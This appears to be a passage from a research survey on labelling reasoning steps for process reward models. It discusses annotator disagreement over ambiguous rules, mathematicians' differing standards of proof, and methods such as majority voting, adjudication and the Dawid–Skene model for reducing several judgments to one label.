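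The two rules don't cover a step that only expresses doubt. In a trace printed by Yang and colleagues, a chord AB of a circle cuts off an arc of 120 degrees, and a point C lies on that arc. The model's first answer is that angle ACB is 60 degrees. It then writes "Wait, no" and that the angle isn't necessarily 60 degrees, but returns to 60. The doubt was justified because C lies on the 120-degree arc, so the angle faces the remaining 240 degrees and measures half of that, 120 degrees. If the doubt is its own step, one annotator could call it correct because it is true, and another could call it incorrect because it doesn't fix the error. If it shares a step with the return to 60 degrees, the whole step is wrong.

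Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing process reward models can recognise when a solution corrects an earlier error. They collected two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer, one without errors and one with errors that were later corrected, and counted both sets as correct.

| Reward model | Judged correct, no errors | Judged correct, repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
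| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the lower scores are a failure depends on the labelling rule. A trace with a repaired error is still faulty under DeepMind's labels, so a reward model is right to reject it, but under Yang and colleagues' rules the same model is penalising good behaviour.

The evidence that labelling the steps after the first error produces a better reward model is weak. Yang and colleagues trained one model on all the labelled steps and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then had each choose the best of 64 solutions per problem. The first model chose a correct solution for 79.2 percent of 500 competition-style problems and the second for 78.0 percent. When the researchers gave the second method extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, it also reached 79.2 percent. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained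 on all the steps did better than either alternative, but only by one or two of the 30 problems.

These labels came from OpenAI's o1 model. Human checkers accepted both its label and its reason for 96.3 percent of the steps they reviewed, compared with 72.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8 percent for GPT-4o. The checkers had studied the same rules and could see the model's reasons, so the figure shows that o1 applied the rules acceptably, but not how often two people labeling separately would agree.

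### Ideas that a model tries and drops

When Yeadon and colleagues' annotators discussed the pilot, they disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, and the researchers settled on a rule. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim while exploring is. For example, a model that tries conservation of energy and then abandons the approach has made an error only if it applied the law incorrectly. The error counts even if no later step depends on it. A mistake that the model later corrects also counts, so the first error in the pencil example would be step 2.

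Annotators have to distinguish suppositions from claims. "The collision loses no energy" is false if energy is lost, but "Suppose the collision loses no energy" doesn't assert anything. "Energy is probably conserved here, let's see" is somewhere between a supposition and a claim.

Other projects treat exploratory steps differently. OpenAI let labellers give the top rating to a sensible attempt that failed. Zheng and colleagues' list of errors for ProcessBench includes unwarranted assumptions but doesn't mention tentative ideas, so an annotator could mark an abandoned guess as an error.

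In the physics dataset, 24 of the 237 traces reached the right answer but contained an error. In 8 of these, the model either abandoned the branch containing the error or explicitly repaired the error before the conclusion. A rule that excused such errors could therefore remove up to a third of the cases currently labelled as having a right answer but faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues themselves warn that the labels for these errors depend heavily on the rubric.

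The reported figures don't show whether the rule improved agreement. Compared with the pilot, the main study had higher agreement on the exact step and lower agreement on whether there was an error, but it compared physicists with AI models and used different traces. A fairer test would have had the six pilot annotators label the same 18 traces again under the final rule.

### What a solution may leave unsaid

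Suppose a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n first shows that if n is even, then n² is also even, so their sum is even. It then states that the odd case is similar. The claim is true, because the square of an odd number is odd and the sum of two odd numbers is even, but the proof omits this reasoning.

Annotators can disagree about a step that reuses an argument about two even numbers for two odd numbers without justifying it. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators that an omitted derivation or a plausible but unsupported claim is not an error unless the claim is demonstrably false, so this step would pass. Under Zheng and colleagues' definition, a missing justification is an error if it is necessary and affects the solution's validity, which each annotator has to decide. Pandit and colleagues called such steps "hand-wavy" and told annotators to check that the earlier argument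 carries over, which is debatable here.

If the proof never mentions odd numbers, no line contains the gap. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the last step as incorrect in such cases or, if the missing case belongs to an intermediate result, the step that states that result. Under the physics rules, the proof would contain no error, because everything it states is true. An annotator without either rule might mark the last step, the end of the even case, or nothing.

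Problems can also omit necessary information. One physics question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of loading cycles but didn't give one. The reference answer assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question, along with others that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. Otherwise, a model that assumed one million would have been marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

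### Testing for ambiguity by sharpening the instruction

If an unclear instruction causes a disagreement, clarifying the instruction should reduce it. Researchers can test this by rewriting the unclear parts, having annotators label the same or similar items again, and comparing agreement before and after. Rewriting won't remove careless errors, but practice may reduce them between rounds. A second group that relabels under the old instruction is therefore a useful comparison.

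Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, followed much of this procedure on seven datasets, none of which involves reasoning steps. Six are classification tasks, and in the seventh annotators pick out medical terms in a text. For each dataset, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items. The researchers collected their questions about categories and borderline cases, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten annotators then labelled each of 1,500 items without seeing one another's labels. The researchers measured agreement on the six classification tasks with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

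| Task | Possible labels | Kappa after clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting billing scenarios | 31 | .84 |
| Classifying product images | 24 | .81 |
| Image attribution | 3 | .59 |
| Relevance of a text to an image | 3 | .56 |
| Classifying social texts | 15 | .45 |
| Disease privacy | 2 | .39 |

Annotators still disagreed substantially on some tasks. In the disease privacy data, an annotator's label matched at least one of the other four annotators' labels 93.9 percent of the time. Because there were only two possible labels, a label went unmatched only when one annotator disagreed with all four others, which must have happened on about 31 percent of the items (0.061 × 5). The low kappa may partly reflect a rare label, but a lone dissenter on almost a third of the items is substantial disagreement, given that the researchers had already clarified the guidelines.

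Ke and colleagues go too far in concluding that the clarification ensures that the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty. Each annotator labelled about 750 items per dataset on average, so some of the dissent is probably carelessness, and ten annotators working through 50 items are unlikely to find every unclear case. The table covers only the final guidelines, so it doesn't show how much disagreement the clarification removed.

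A rule change can also raise agreement without changing how annotators see a step. Suppose half of a group think step 3 of the pencil solution is good reasoning from a bad number, and half think it is simply wrong. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, they would all mark it incorrect. Agreement on that step would rise to 100 percent even if nobody changed their mind, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn the rule.

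A rule can also raise agreement by replacing the question with an easier one. Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to label the first false step, partly to avoid a less reliable judgement about which step was most responsible for the final answer. In their example for annotators, a model writes in step 2 that an object falls from a height of 2R, when the problem gives R. Under their rule, annotators label step 2, even though a separate error in step 7 produces the wrong numerical answer.

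To check whether a new rule clarified the instructions or simply dictated a label, researchers could ask annotators which label they would have chosen without it. If most would now choose the same label, the old instruction was probably unclear. If many would still choose different labels, the rule has hidden a difference in what they expect of good reasoning.

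## Disagreement caused by different standards of good reasoning

Two annotators can interpret a step and its instruction the same way and still disagree about whether to accept the step. Research mathematicians are a good group to study for such disagreements because few people are better trained to follow an argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 of them to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. Twenty-nine (27 percent) called it valid and 80 called it invalid.

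### One calculus argument, two verdicts

The conclusion was familiar to all of them: the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The argument reached it by making substitutions and taking limits, according to Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars quote famous mathematicians. An argument of this type, though not necessarily the one in the study, could start from the rule for integrating powers of a positive number x:

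$$\int x^k\,dx = \frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1} + c \qquad (k \neq -1)$$

As k approaches −1, the fraction approaches ln x and the function on the left approaches 1/x, so the integral of 1/x must be ln x + c. The last step assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but false for some other families of functions. One mathematician automatically fills in the reason it holds here and accepts the argument, while another rejects the argument because the writer left that reason out.

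Two mathematicians picked at random from the 109 would have given the same verdict about 61 percent of the time. The 80 who rejected the argument gave three different reasons, so if they had been annotators marking the first wrong step, they might well have marked different steps.

Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. When Inglis and colleagues showed participants a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting the argument, those who had accepted the argument usually kept their verdict. The researchers conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

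Hanna and Larvor are more cautious because nobody knows how carefully the participants read, and people tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. The 29 may also have meant only that they could turn the argument into a valid one, in which case all 109 could share a definition of validity and differ over whether this text meets it. In a seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) similarly objected that the data do not support the conclusion that proof has no objective standard. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) studied how people describe proof and found that mathematicians broadly agree on how people should describe what mathematicians mean by "proof".

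Hasty reading probably explains only part of the disagreement. It would explain why the accepters were less confident, but someone who had simply missed a gap should change the verdict once a colleague points it out, and most of the accepters didn't. The objection about a shared definition is stronger, and it may well defeat the claim that mathematicians mean different things by "valid". But it does little to help anyone who needs labels, because annotators who share a definition can still differ over how much work a writer may leave to the reader. One annotator accepts a step because she can repair it, while another rejects the same step because it needs repair.

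*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) uses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs by how they arose. The writer may have worked out a passage but left it out as unnecessary for the audience, the writer may never have checked the passage, or the conclusion may not follow in the way the writer had in mind. Only the third kind of gap is always a mistake. Annotators see only the text, so they can't tell whether the writer worked out a missing passage or never checked it.

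### Standard methods and unusual ones

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. The mathematicians agreed strongly about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered atypical. They also knew that many colleagues might judge these two differently, and said their own verdicts depended on context.

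The two studies are consistent if disagreement is concentrated on particular kinds of reasoning steps. The calculus argument had an elementary conclusion, but it may not have reached it in a standard way. Mathematicians are also very good at settling disputes once they talk to one another, and *Rigour and proof*, a philosophical paper on how people learn to read and write proofs, tries to explain why. But the participants in these studies judged alone, as annotators usually do.

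A third experiment, which Hanna and Larvor describe, is closest to step labelling because it asked about single inferences. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed mathematics professors inferences that someone had drawn from a graph in an undergraduate analysis class. Someone who concludes from the graph of x − sin x that the function is always increasing, for instance, relies on a precisely drawn curve, because the graph of a slightly different function would look the same and might dip somewhere. But a reader who already knows that the function is always increasing can see from even a crude sketch that it crosses zero only once. Very few professors accepted inferences that needed a precise drawing, while a little more than half accepted those that didn't.

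Professors split almost evenly on one kind of step, and there is no sign that either half had misread the graph. If the same holds for step labels, annotators with similar training should agree on most steps in a routine solution and disagree mainly on a few kinds of step, such as an appeal to a diagram or a computer calculation that nobody has checked by hand.

### Same ranking, different cutoffs

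Mathematicians disagree more when asked about the qualities of a proof. In 2016, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 of them to rate how well twenty adjectives described one short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, a result in geometry. According to Hanna and Larvor, the mathematicians fell into three groups. The first rated the proof as beautiful, precise and useful, the second found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third gave it low ratings on everything. Neither field of expertise nor career stage predicted which group a mathematician belonged to.

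Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. They gave 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs of the same theorem and asked which proof in each pair explained it better. Agreement was extremely high. The researchers take this as evidence against the 2016 study's suggestion that mathematicians differ widely in how they evaluate proofs, although that study's twenty adjectives did not include "explanatory".

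Two features of the newer study probably helped. The researchers told participants to judge how well a proof accounts for why the theorem holds, regardless of whether it would help any particular person understand. Without that instruction, some might have judged the proof itself and others its effect on a student. The researchers also asked for comparisons, because people are more consistent at saying which of two rooms is hotter than at putting a figure on the temperature. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proof $i$ a value $\beta_i$ and assumes that people prefer it to proof $j$ with probability

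$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If two proofs are one unit apart, the model predicts that 73 percent of judgments will favour the better one. It estimates one set of values for the whole group, so the group can produce a stable ranking even though its members often disagree about close pairs.

Comparing steps also spares annotators from deciding how good a step must be to be accepted. Suppose four versions of a step range from bare assertion to full derivation, and two annotators rank them in the same order. One accepts everything except the bare assertion, and the other accepts only the full derivation. They agree on all six comparisons but on only two of the four accept-or-reject labels. Researchers who collected only the labels could easily conclude that the two annotators have different ideas of what makes a step good, when one is just stricter.

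This may explain much of the disagreement over missing justification, but the evidence is indirect. The 38 mathematicians compared whole proofs, and explaining a theorem well is different from justifying a step. A project could test the idea with little effort by showing annotators pairs of steps they have already labelled and asking which step in each pair is better justified.

### Whether the conflicts are only unstated purposes

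A sceptic could say that none of this involves different standards. Proofs for a research journal, an exam and a popular article need different amounts of detail, so people who seem to disagree may just have different uses in mind. Interviews with nine mathematicians at an American university, reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), give this view some support. Each mathematician read shortened proofs of three propositions that might come up in a first course on writing proofs.

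One proposition was that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. The proof uses 101! + 2, 101! + 3 and so on up to 101! + 101. The first is divisible by 2, the second by 3 and the last by 101. The shortened versions left out details such as the definitions of new variables. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the proof in a lecture, and later said that a student had written the same text. Most of the mathematicians accepted it when they thought it was a colleague's, but were more critical when they thought it was a student's.

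The interviews point to two causes. The first is trust in the author, which probably makes a reader check less carefully. One mathematician said that she would expect a colleague's proof to be correct, and that if it seemed wrong she would wonder whether the student's notes were at fault. The second is that readers who have checked a step still judge whether the omission suits the occasion. Other mathematicians welcomed gaps in a lecture because students would have to work out the missing reasons, but wanted students in a first course on proof to spell everything out. One would have accepted the shortened proof about consecutive numbers from a student in a more advanced course.

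Everyone read the proofs first as a colleague's work and then as a student's, so some of the extra criticism may have come from a second reading, or from the request to mark the student's version out of ten. Still, other work also suggests that standards depend on a proof's context. Weber and Czocher's mathematicians were less tolerant of a gap when a proof had to establish a new result than when it appeared in an expository journal for recreation, and they considered whether the intended reader could fill it. Greiffenhagen, in *Social Studies of Science*, distinguishes between reading a paper to referee it, to find ideas for one's own research, and to learn.

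If unstated purposes fully explained the disagreement, stating the purpose should remove it. In the graph experiment, the professors knew that the inferences came up in an undergraduate class, yet they still divided almost evenly over the second type. The sceptic can reasonably answer that "undergraduate class" is too vague, because all nine interviewed mathematicians said that an instructor's expectations affect the marking. But if every remaining difference is put down to a finer difference of purpose, no experiment could count against the explanation. Testing it requires writing down who will read the step and what for, then checking whether the labels converge.

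Instructions for step labelling often don't say who the reasoning is written for. OpenAI's 30-second rule for verifying a step implies a reader with little time. Without such a rule, one annotator may treat the model as a student who must show the working, while another may treat it as a colleague whose omissions are harmless. Specifying the reader would probably resolve many of these disagreements, but it might not resolve them all, since QEDBENCH's graders penalised some omissions that their instructions seemed to allow.

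### A dispute that formal checking may not settle

Some disagreements between experts last for years. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, in which he claims to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide any of the three. For 15 + 28 = 43, d is 9,030, which is far larger than c. For 1 + 63 = 64, d is 42, which is smaller than c. The conjecture says that for every positive ε, only finitely many triples have c larger than $d^{1+\varepsilon}$.

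Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, says that Mochizuki's proof has an unbridgeable gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. He and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing it with Mochizuki. They then argued that several copies of the same mathematical object in the proof are interchangeable, and that the proof fails when they are treated that way. Mochizuki agrees that the simplified theory is absurd but denies that it is his, because he thinks the proof depends on keeping the copies distinct. He edits the journal that accepted the papers in 2020, though a special committee handled them without him, and the disputed proof appeared broadly unchanged.

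Aberdein argues that this is a deep disagreement, one that resists rational resolution even when neither side is careless or stubborn. He uses four conditions from the philosopher Michael Lynch:

- Both sides want to find out the same thing.
- They rely on different principles for finding it out, which can lead to incompatible beliefs.
- No further principle that both accept would settle the matter.
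- Each side can defend its principle only with an argument that already assumes it.

In this case, the two sides disagree about who counts as an expert. Mochizuki says around ten mathematicians understand the theory well enough to judge it, and his critics deny being unqualified. Peer review has not settled the dispute. Scholze wrote in one of the two main reviewing journals that the argument is not a proof, while the reviewer for the other, an ally of Mochizuki, did not mention the objection.

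Formal checking, in which someone translates a proof into a language that lets a computer verify every inference, could settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof only in his favour. Aberdein argues that the translator would first have to decide whether the copies are interchangeable, which is the question in dispute. He is right about the case where the translation fails, because Mochizuki could say that the translator had misunderstood the theory. But if Mochizuki's supporters formalised their own reading of the proof and the computer accepted it all the way to the conjecture, it would be hard to see what was left of the objection to the proof.

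The difficulty is smaller for ordinary steps. To formalise the earlier proof that n² + n is always even, somebody has to write out the odd case, which the proof omits as similar, and the computer then confirms that the claim is true. But annotators who disagree about that step already know the claim is true. They disagree about whether the writer should have supplied the argument, which the computer can't check.

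### How to recognise a conflict of standards

When labels vary with annotators' backgrounds, as they did among pure and applied mathematicians, the annotators may be applying different standards. But knowledge also varies with background, so gaps in knowledge, like those of the IMProofBench graders who didn't know a cited theorem, would produce the same pattern. A lack of correlation with background is also weak evidence that annotators share a standard, because the 112 mathematicians who rated the Sylvester–Gallai proof formed three distinct groups that neither field nor seniority could explain.

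A disagreement that survives discussion is better evidence of different standards, since discussion rules out most slips. In the calculus study, the mathematicians who accepted the argument had heard an objection to it and mostly stood by their verdicts. But the study doesn't show whether the other 80 would have changed their verdicts after hearing a good defence of the argument. The abc dispute survived days of face-to-face discussion and may still come down to a mathematical mistake by one side. Aberdein calls the relation between the two versions of the theory ultimately a matter of fact.

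The best sign that a disagreement comes from different standards is that each side can state the other's reason in words the other accepts. The abc dispute fails this test, since Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix describe a different theory. They disagree about what the argument is, so their dispute is a poor example of people who understand a step the same way but want different amounts of support for it. The mathematicians Weber and Czocher studied came closer to passing, since they knew that colleagues might judge a visual proof differently, but knowing this is easier than giving a colleague's reason.

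An annotation project could test whether a disagreement comes from a slip or a misreading. When two annotators still disagree after reading each other's explanations, each would write the best case for the other's label, and the other would say whether it is fair. If both cases are judged fair and neither annotator changes their label, a slip or a misreading is unlikely. The test takes time, so it would make sense only for a sample of disputed steps. It also favours people who write well, and an annotator with a consistent but unspoken standard could fail it.

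### Justification and moral values

A conflict of standards is also called a value conflict, which can mislead because it suggests moral or political values. The mathematicians disagreed about how much justification is enough and, in the visual and computer-assisted cases, about what kind of justification counts. Nothing in these studies suggests that politics or morality played a part. Someone who wants every limit justified may value rigour more than a colleague does, but rigour is a standard for arguments, not for how people should treat one another. Results on toxic comments, where annotators' backgrounds may affect what they find offensive, are therefore weak evidence about disagreement over proofs, and the reverse is also true.

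Both kinds of disagreement can occur in a single step when the subject is medicine or law. Suppose a trace includes the step "The drug lowers this patient's yearly risk of stroke from 4 percent to 3 percent, so she should take it despite the nausea." One doctor rejects the step because it gives no source for the figures. Another accepts the figures but rejects the step because a one-point reduction isn't worth daily nausea, or because the choice belongs to the patient. A third accepts the step. If the first two doctors can only give a single negative label, their different reasons are lost. If the developers split the sentence at the comma, the doctors could judge the evidence about risk separately from the decision to recommend the drug, and the first doctor's objection to the missing source wouldn't be mistaken for a view about treatment.

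## Reducing several judgments to one label

Most process reward models train on one label per step, so developers have to settle disagreements like the three doctors' before training. They can ask only one person, or ask several and choose the label by a vote, a further expert or a statistical model. Choosing the label in any of these three ways reduces careless mistakes, but when annotators apply different standards, there may be no true label to find.

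### One annotator per step

If only one person labels each step, disagreement never appears in the data. Lightman and colleagues describe checking PRM800K labellers against gold labels but mention no vote among labellers. In the main physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators returned 204 complete annotations on 198 traces, so at most six traces had a second human annotator. Pairs of annotators in their pilot named the same first error less than half the time, so a second physicist might well have marked a different step in many of these traces.

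Some projects add checks to the single label. Before the main work on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues labelled three model responses themselves, went through samples with the annotators and revised the instructions. They later spot-checked each batch. These checks should catch misread instructions early, but they don't produce a second independent set of labels.

With 3,000 judgments, a project can label 3,000 steps once or 1,000 steps three times. If annotators are right 80 percent of the time, labeling once gives about 600 wrong labels out of 3,000, while taking the majority of three gives about 104 out of 1,000. The larger set may be better for training, since models tolerate random errors fairly well. Cleaner labels matter more for a test set, because a wrong label can cause a model's correct answer to be scored as a mistake.

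### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three annotators judge independently whether a step is correct, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If five annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority label is right 94.2 percent of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy on steps that most annotators get wrong. If only 40 percent of annotators notice a subtle error, a majority of three will notice it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of five only 32 percent.

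The gain from majority voting also depends on annotators making independent mistakes. Suppose one step in ten misleads every annotator, and each annotator is right on 89 percent of the other steps, which is still 80 percent overall. Three annotators then give the right label 87 percent of the time and five give it 89 percent, but no panel can exceed 90 percent. The puzzle about Alice and Bob's coloured balls may contain such a step. Annotators who all see the same reference solution could also all mislabel a step that uses a different valid method.

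ProcessBench allows a rough test of this arithmetic. If each expert had the same chance of naming the accepted answer on every solution, and wrong answers never matched, that chance would have to be about 61 percent for 70 percent of solutions to get three matching answers within five votes. About 23 of every 100 solutions would then be settled after three votes, 27 after a fourth and 21 after a fifth. The estimates from Zheng and colleagues' figures are 46, 13 and 11. Extra votes resolve fewer solutions than the calculation suggests, evidently because many solutions are easy for everyone while a sizeable minority stay in dispute.

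### When annotators split 3–2 over standards

The arithmetic above assumes that each step has a true label. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even says that the odd case is similar. Three of five annotators accept this step and two want the odd case written out, though all five know the claim is true. The majority label is "correct", so a reward model gets the same training target as if all five had accepted the step.

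If 60 percent of all qualified annotators would accept the step, the majority of a random panel of five accepts it 68 percent of the time. Two such panels would give it opposite labels 43 percent of the time. A panel of 101 would accept it about 98 percent of the time, so its label is much more stable. But the label only reflects which standard is more common among the people the developer hired. A developer who recruited more teachers and fewer researchers might get the opposite label, and it could be just as stable.

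### Voting until enough annotators agree

Zheng and colleagues collected answers on each solution until three experts agreed, with a limit of five experts, which saves work on easy solutions. By the estimates above, they needed just under four answers per solution on average.

The rule treats the two possible verdicts unequally, because experts who agree that a solution contains an error can still disagree about which step is wrong. Suppose two of five experts find no error and the other three mark steps 3, 4 and 6 respectively. Zheng and colleagues would discard the solution, even though most of the experts think it is flawed. Sun and colleagues similarly discard a solution if three annotators give three different answers, even when two of them found an error. *AudioProcessBench* applies the same rule to traces that go to a third person.

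A project could instead keep these solutions by voting on step labels derived from where each annotator puts the first error. Suppose three annotators put it at step 3, at step 5 and nowhere. DeepMind's rule treats every step from the first error onwards as incorrect, so two of the three annotators count steps 3 and 4 as correct, and two count step 5 as incorrect. The vote puts the first error at step 5, the median of the three answers. Only one annotator chose that step, so the label would be a poor test of whether a model can locate errors. It may be good enough for training, since two annotators agree that the reasoning has gone wrong by step 5.

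### Sending disputes to a further expert

In adjudication, two people label each step and another decides when they differ. If both annotators are right 80 percent of the time, they agree on the right label for 64 percent of steps, agree on the wrong one for 4 percent and disagree on 32 percent. An adjudicator of the same ability raises accuracy to 89.6 percent, the same as a majority vote of three annotators, with an average of 2.32 judgments per step instead of three. An adjudicator who is right 95 percent of the time raises accuracy to 94.4 percent, slightly better than a majority vote of five. But the adjudicator never sees the 4 percent of steps on which both annotators made the same mistake.

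*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of whether reasoning steps are faithful to a given text, had pairs of annotators label each step independently. A fifth person with research experience settled conflicts after talking to both annotators. Kappa between the paired annotators was .82 for whether a step was faithful and .75 for the type of error, but these scores are little evidence of how well the fifth person settled conflicts.

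*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, gives the adjudicator a larger role. Annotators and an AI judge only flag possible errors, and the adjudicator decides whether each one is real. A subtle problem that only one annotator notices can therefore still affect the label, whereas a majority vote would discard it. The study compares adjudication by a medical expert with adjudication against authoritative published sources. The two could reach different verdicts on a text that follows published guidance but that a clinician thinks is misleading, so the choice of adjudicator can also affect what counts as an error.

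At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues adjudicated the labels in their validation set of 162 solutions and 913 steps themselves. Using it to compare reward models, they found that one trained only on final answers matched the step labels 85 percent of the time but the labels it was trained on only 77 percent. The 85 percent figure partly measures agreement with the researchers' own reading of what counts as a major mistake, though that probably makes little difference in grade-school arithmetic.

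### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

Voting gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on a similar problem in patient records, where observers make errors and nobody has the true answers. Their method estimates each observer's error rates and the true labels together.

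Let $e^w[k,c]$ be the probability that annotator $w$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $c$, and let $p_c$ be the share of steps whose true label is $c$. The method alternates between estimating the error rates by counting, using the current estimates of the true labels, and inferring the true labels from those error rates. It usually starts from the shares of votes. The manual page for Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, which applies the method, describes both steps.

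The E-step (for expectation) holds the error rates fixed and estimates the true label $z_j$ of each step $j$ from the labels $y_j^w$ that annotators gave it:

$$P(z_j = c) \propto p_c \prod_w e^w[y_j^w, c]$$

The M-step (for maximisation) holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates each annotator's error rates, along with $p_c$. It counts each step partly as correct and partly as incorrect, in proportion to its current probabilities:

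$$e^w[k,c] = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j^w = k} P(z_j = c)}{\sum_j P(z_j = c)}$$

Both sums cover only the reasoning steps that annotator $w$ labelled. The program repeats its two steps until the estimates settle, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

For example, suppose one annotator, who is right 90 percent of the time, rejects a step, and two others, who are each right 60 percent of the time, accept it. If half of all steps are incorrect, the odds that this step is incorrect are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the method overrules the majority. If only a tenth of steps are incorrect, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the method accepts the step.

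The method can also correct for strictness. Suppose an annotator rejects 98 percent of incorrect steps and half of the correct ones. An acceptance from this annotator is strong evidence that the step is correct (25 to 1), while a rejection is only weak evidence that it is incorrect (about 2 to 1). This works well if the annotator rejects good steps by mistake. If the annotator demands more justification than the others, the method treats that stricter standard as a 50 percent error rate on correct steps.

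The method also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, so it overestimates the accuracy of people who share a misconception. It needs several people to label the same steps, and it fits first-error labels badly because the possible answers change with the length of the trace.

### What a benchmark loses by discarding disputes

A benchmark that keeps only the items its annotators agreed on measures a model's skill on those items. Suppose a model gets 88 percent of the kept solutions right and, as in ProcessBench, the annotators discarded about 30 percent of all solutions. If every discarded solution has a right answer, the model's accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 62 to 92 percent. If some have no right answer, nobody can calculate the full score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions could bias the mix of problems, and suggest that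 the discarded ones may have been too hard for their annotators. Some may have been, but others were probably solutions on which capable experts chose neighbouring steps.

Discarding solutions also affects the error rates measured for the models that wrote them. Among kept solutions with a right final answer, annotators found an error in 3.5 percent for GSM8K problems and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models make more hidden errors on harder problems. If 30 percent of the right-answer solutions in each set were also discarded, the true share with an error could be anywhere from 2 to 32 percent for GSM8K and from 36 to 66 percent for Omni-MATH. The conclusion would still hold for these two sets, the easiest and hardest, though only narrowly in the worst case, and the actual discard rate for each set is unknown.

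Selecting traces by whether AI labellers agree on them can make a benchmark harder or easier. *GRACE* drew its 437 test traces from those on which AI judges disagreed, because the researchers expected those to be hard to annotate. A model's score on that set probably understates how well it would do on ordinary traces. In *AudioProcessBench*, two people reviewed 200 traces on which two AI labellers had agreed. The two reviewers agreed with each other on over 95 percent of error positions, which suggests that traces on which AI labellers agree tend to be easy. A benchmark made only of such traces would overstate how well most models do on ordinary ones.

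### Reporting a range instead

When Uesato and colleagues measured how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning, they left disagreements between their two raters unresolved. They reported the average of the raters' error rates, along with a lower figure that counts only errors both raters saw and an upper figure that counts errors either rater saw. The table shows five of their ten models.

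| How the model learned and chose its answers | Both raters | Average | Either rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, most common answer | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Trained on worked solutions, most common answer | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers, most common answer | 4.6% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Worked solutions, process reward model chooses | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
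| Worked solutions, then training against an outcome reward model, which also chooses | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

The width of each range is the share of traces on which the raters disagreed, which is 23.8 percent for the first model. If the researchers had discarded those traces, they would have reported an error rate of 10.4 percent (7.9 out of 76.2), about half the average and a third of the upper figure. If an adjudicator had settled the disagreements, the rate could have been anywhere from 7.9 to 31.7 percent.

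The ranges show which comparisons depend on the rule. The first model has a higher error rate than the second under every rule. But adding final-answer training to the second model raises its average error rate from 11.4 to 12.1 percent and lowers the rate at which both raters find an error from 4.8 to 4.6 percent. Uesato and colleagues note that this difference isn't statistically significant. The order of the last two models also depends on the rule.

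The ranges don't include errors that both raters missed or account for random variation from testing each model on only 200 traces.

### Turning "neutral" into yes or no

The neutral label in PRM800K creates a similar problem after annotation. Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model to predict all three labels and decided only at test time whether neutral steps should count as positive or negative. They also tried scoring a solution by multiplying its step scores and by taking the lowest. The table shows how often the top-scoring solution was right on their 500 test problems.

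| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor. The choice changes the result by four problems out of 500 with the product, and by one problem in the other direction with the lowest score.

The effect on a single solution can be far larger. Suppose a ten-step solution contains eight useful steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being positive and 8 percent of being neutral, and two harmless restatements, each with a 10 percent chance of being positive and 88 percent of being neutral. The product of the step scores is about 0.82 if neutral counts as positive and about 0.004 if it counts as negative. The choice of rule may have mattered so little overall because the reward model could pick from up to 1,860 candidates per problem,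 many of them correct. The test checks only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether one rule selects clearer or less repetitive solutions.

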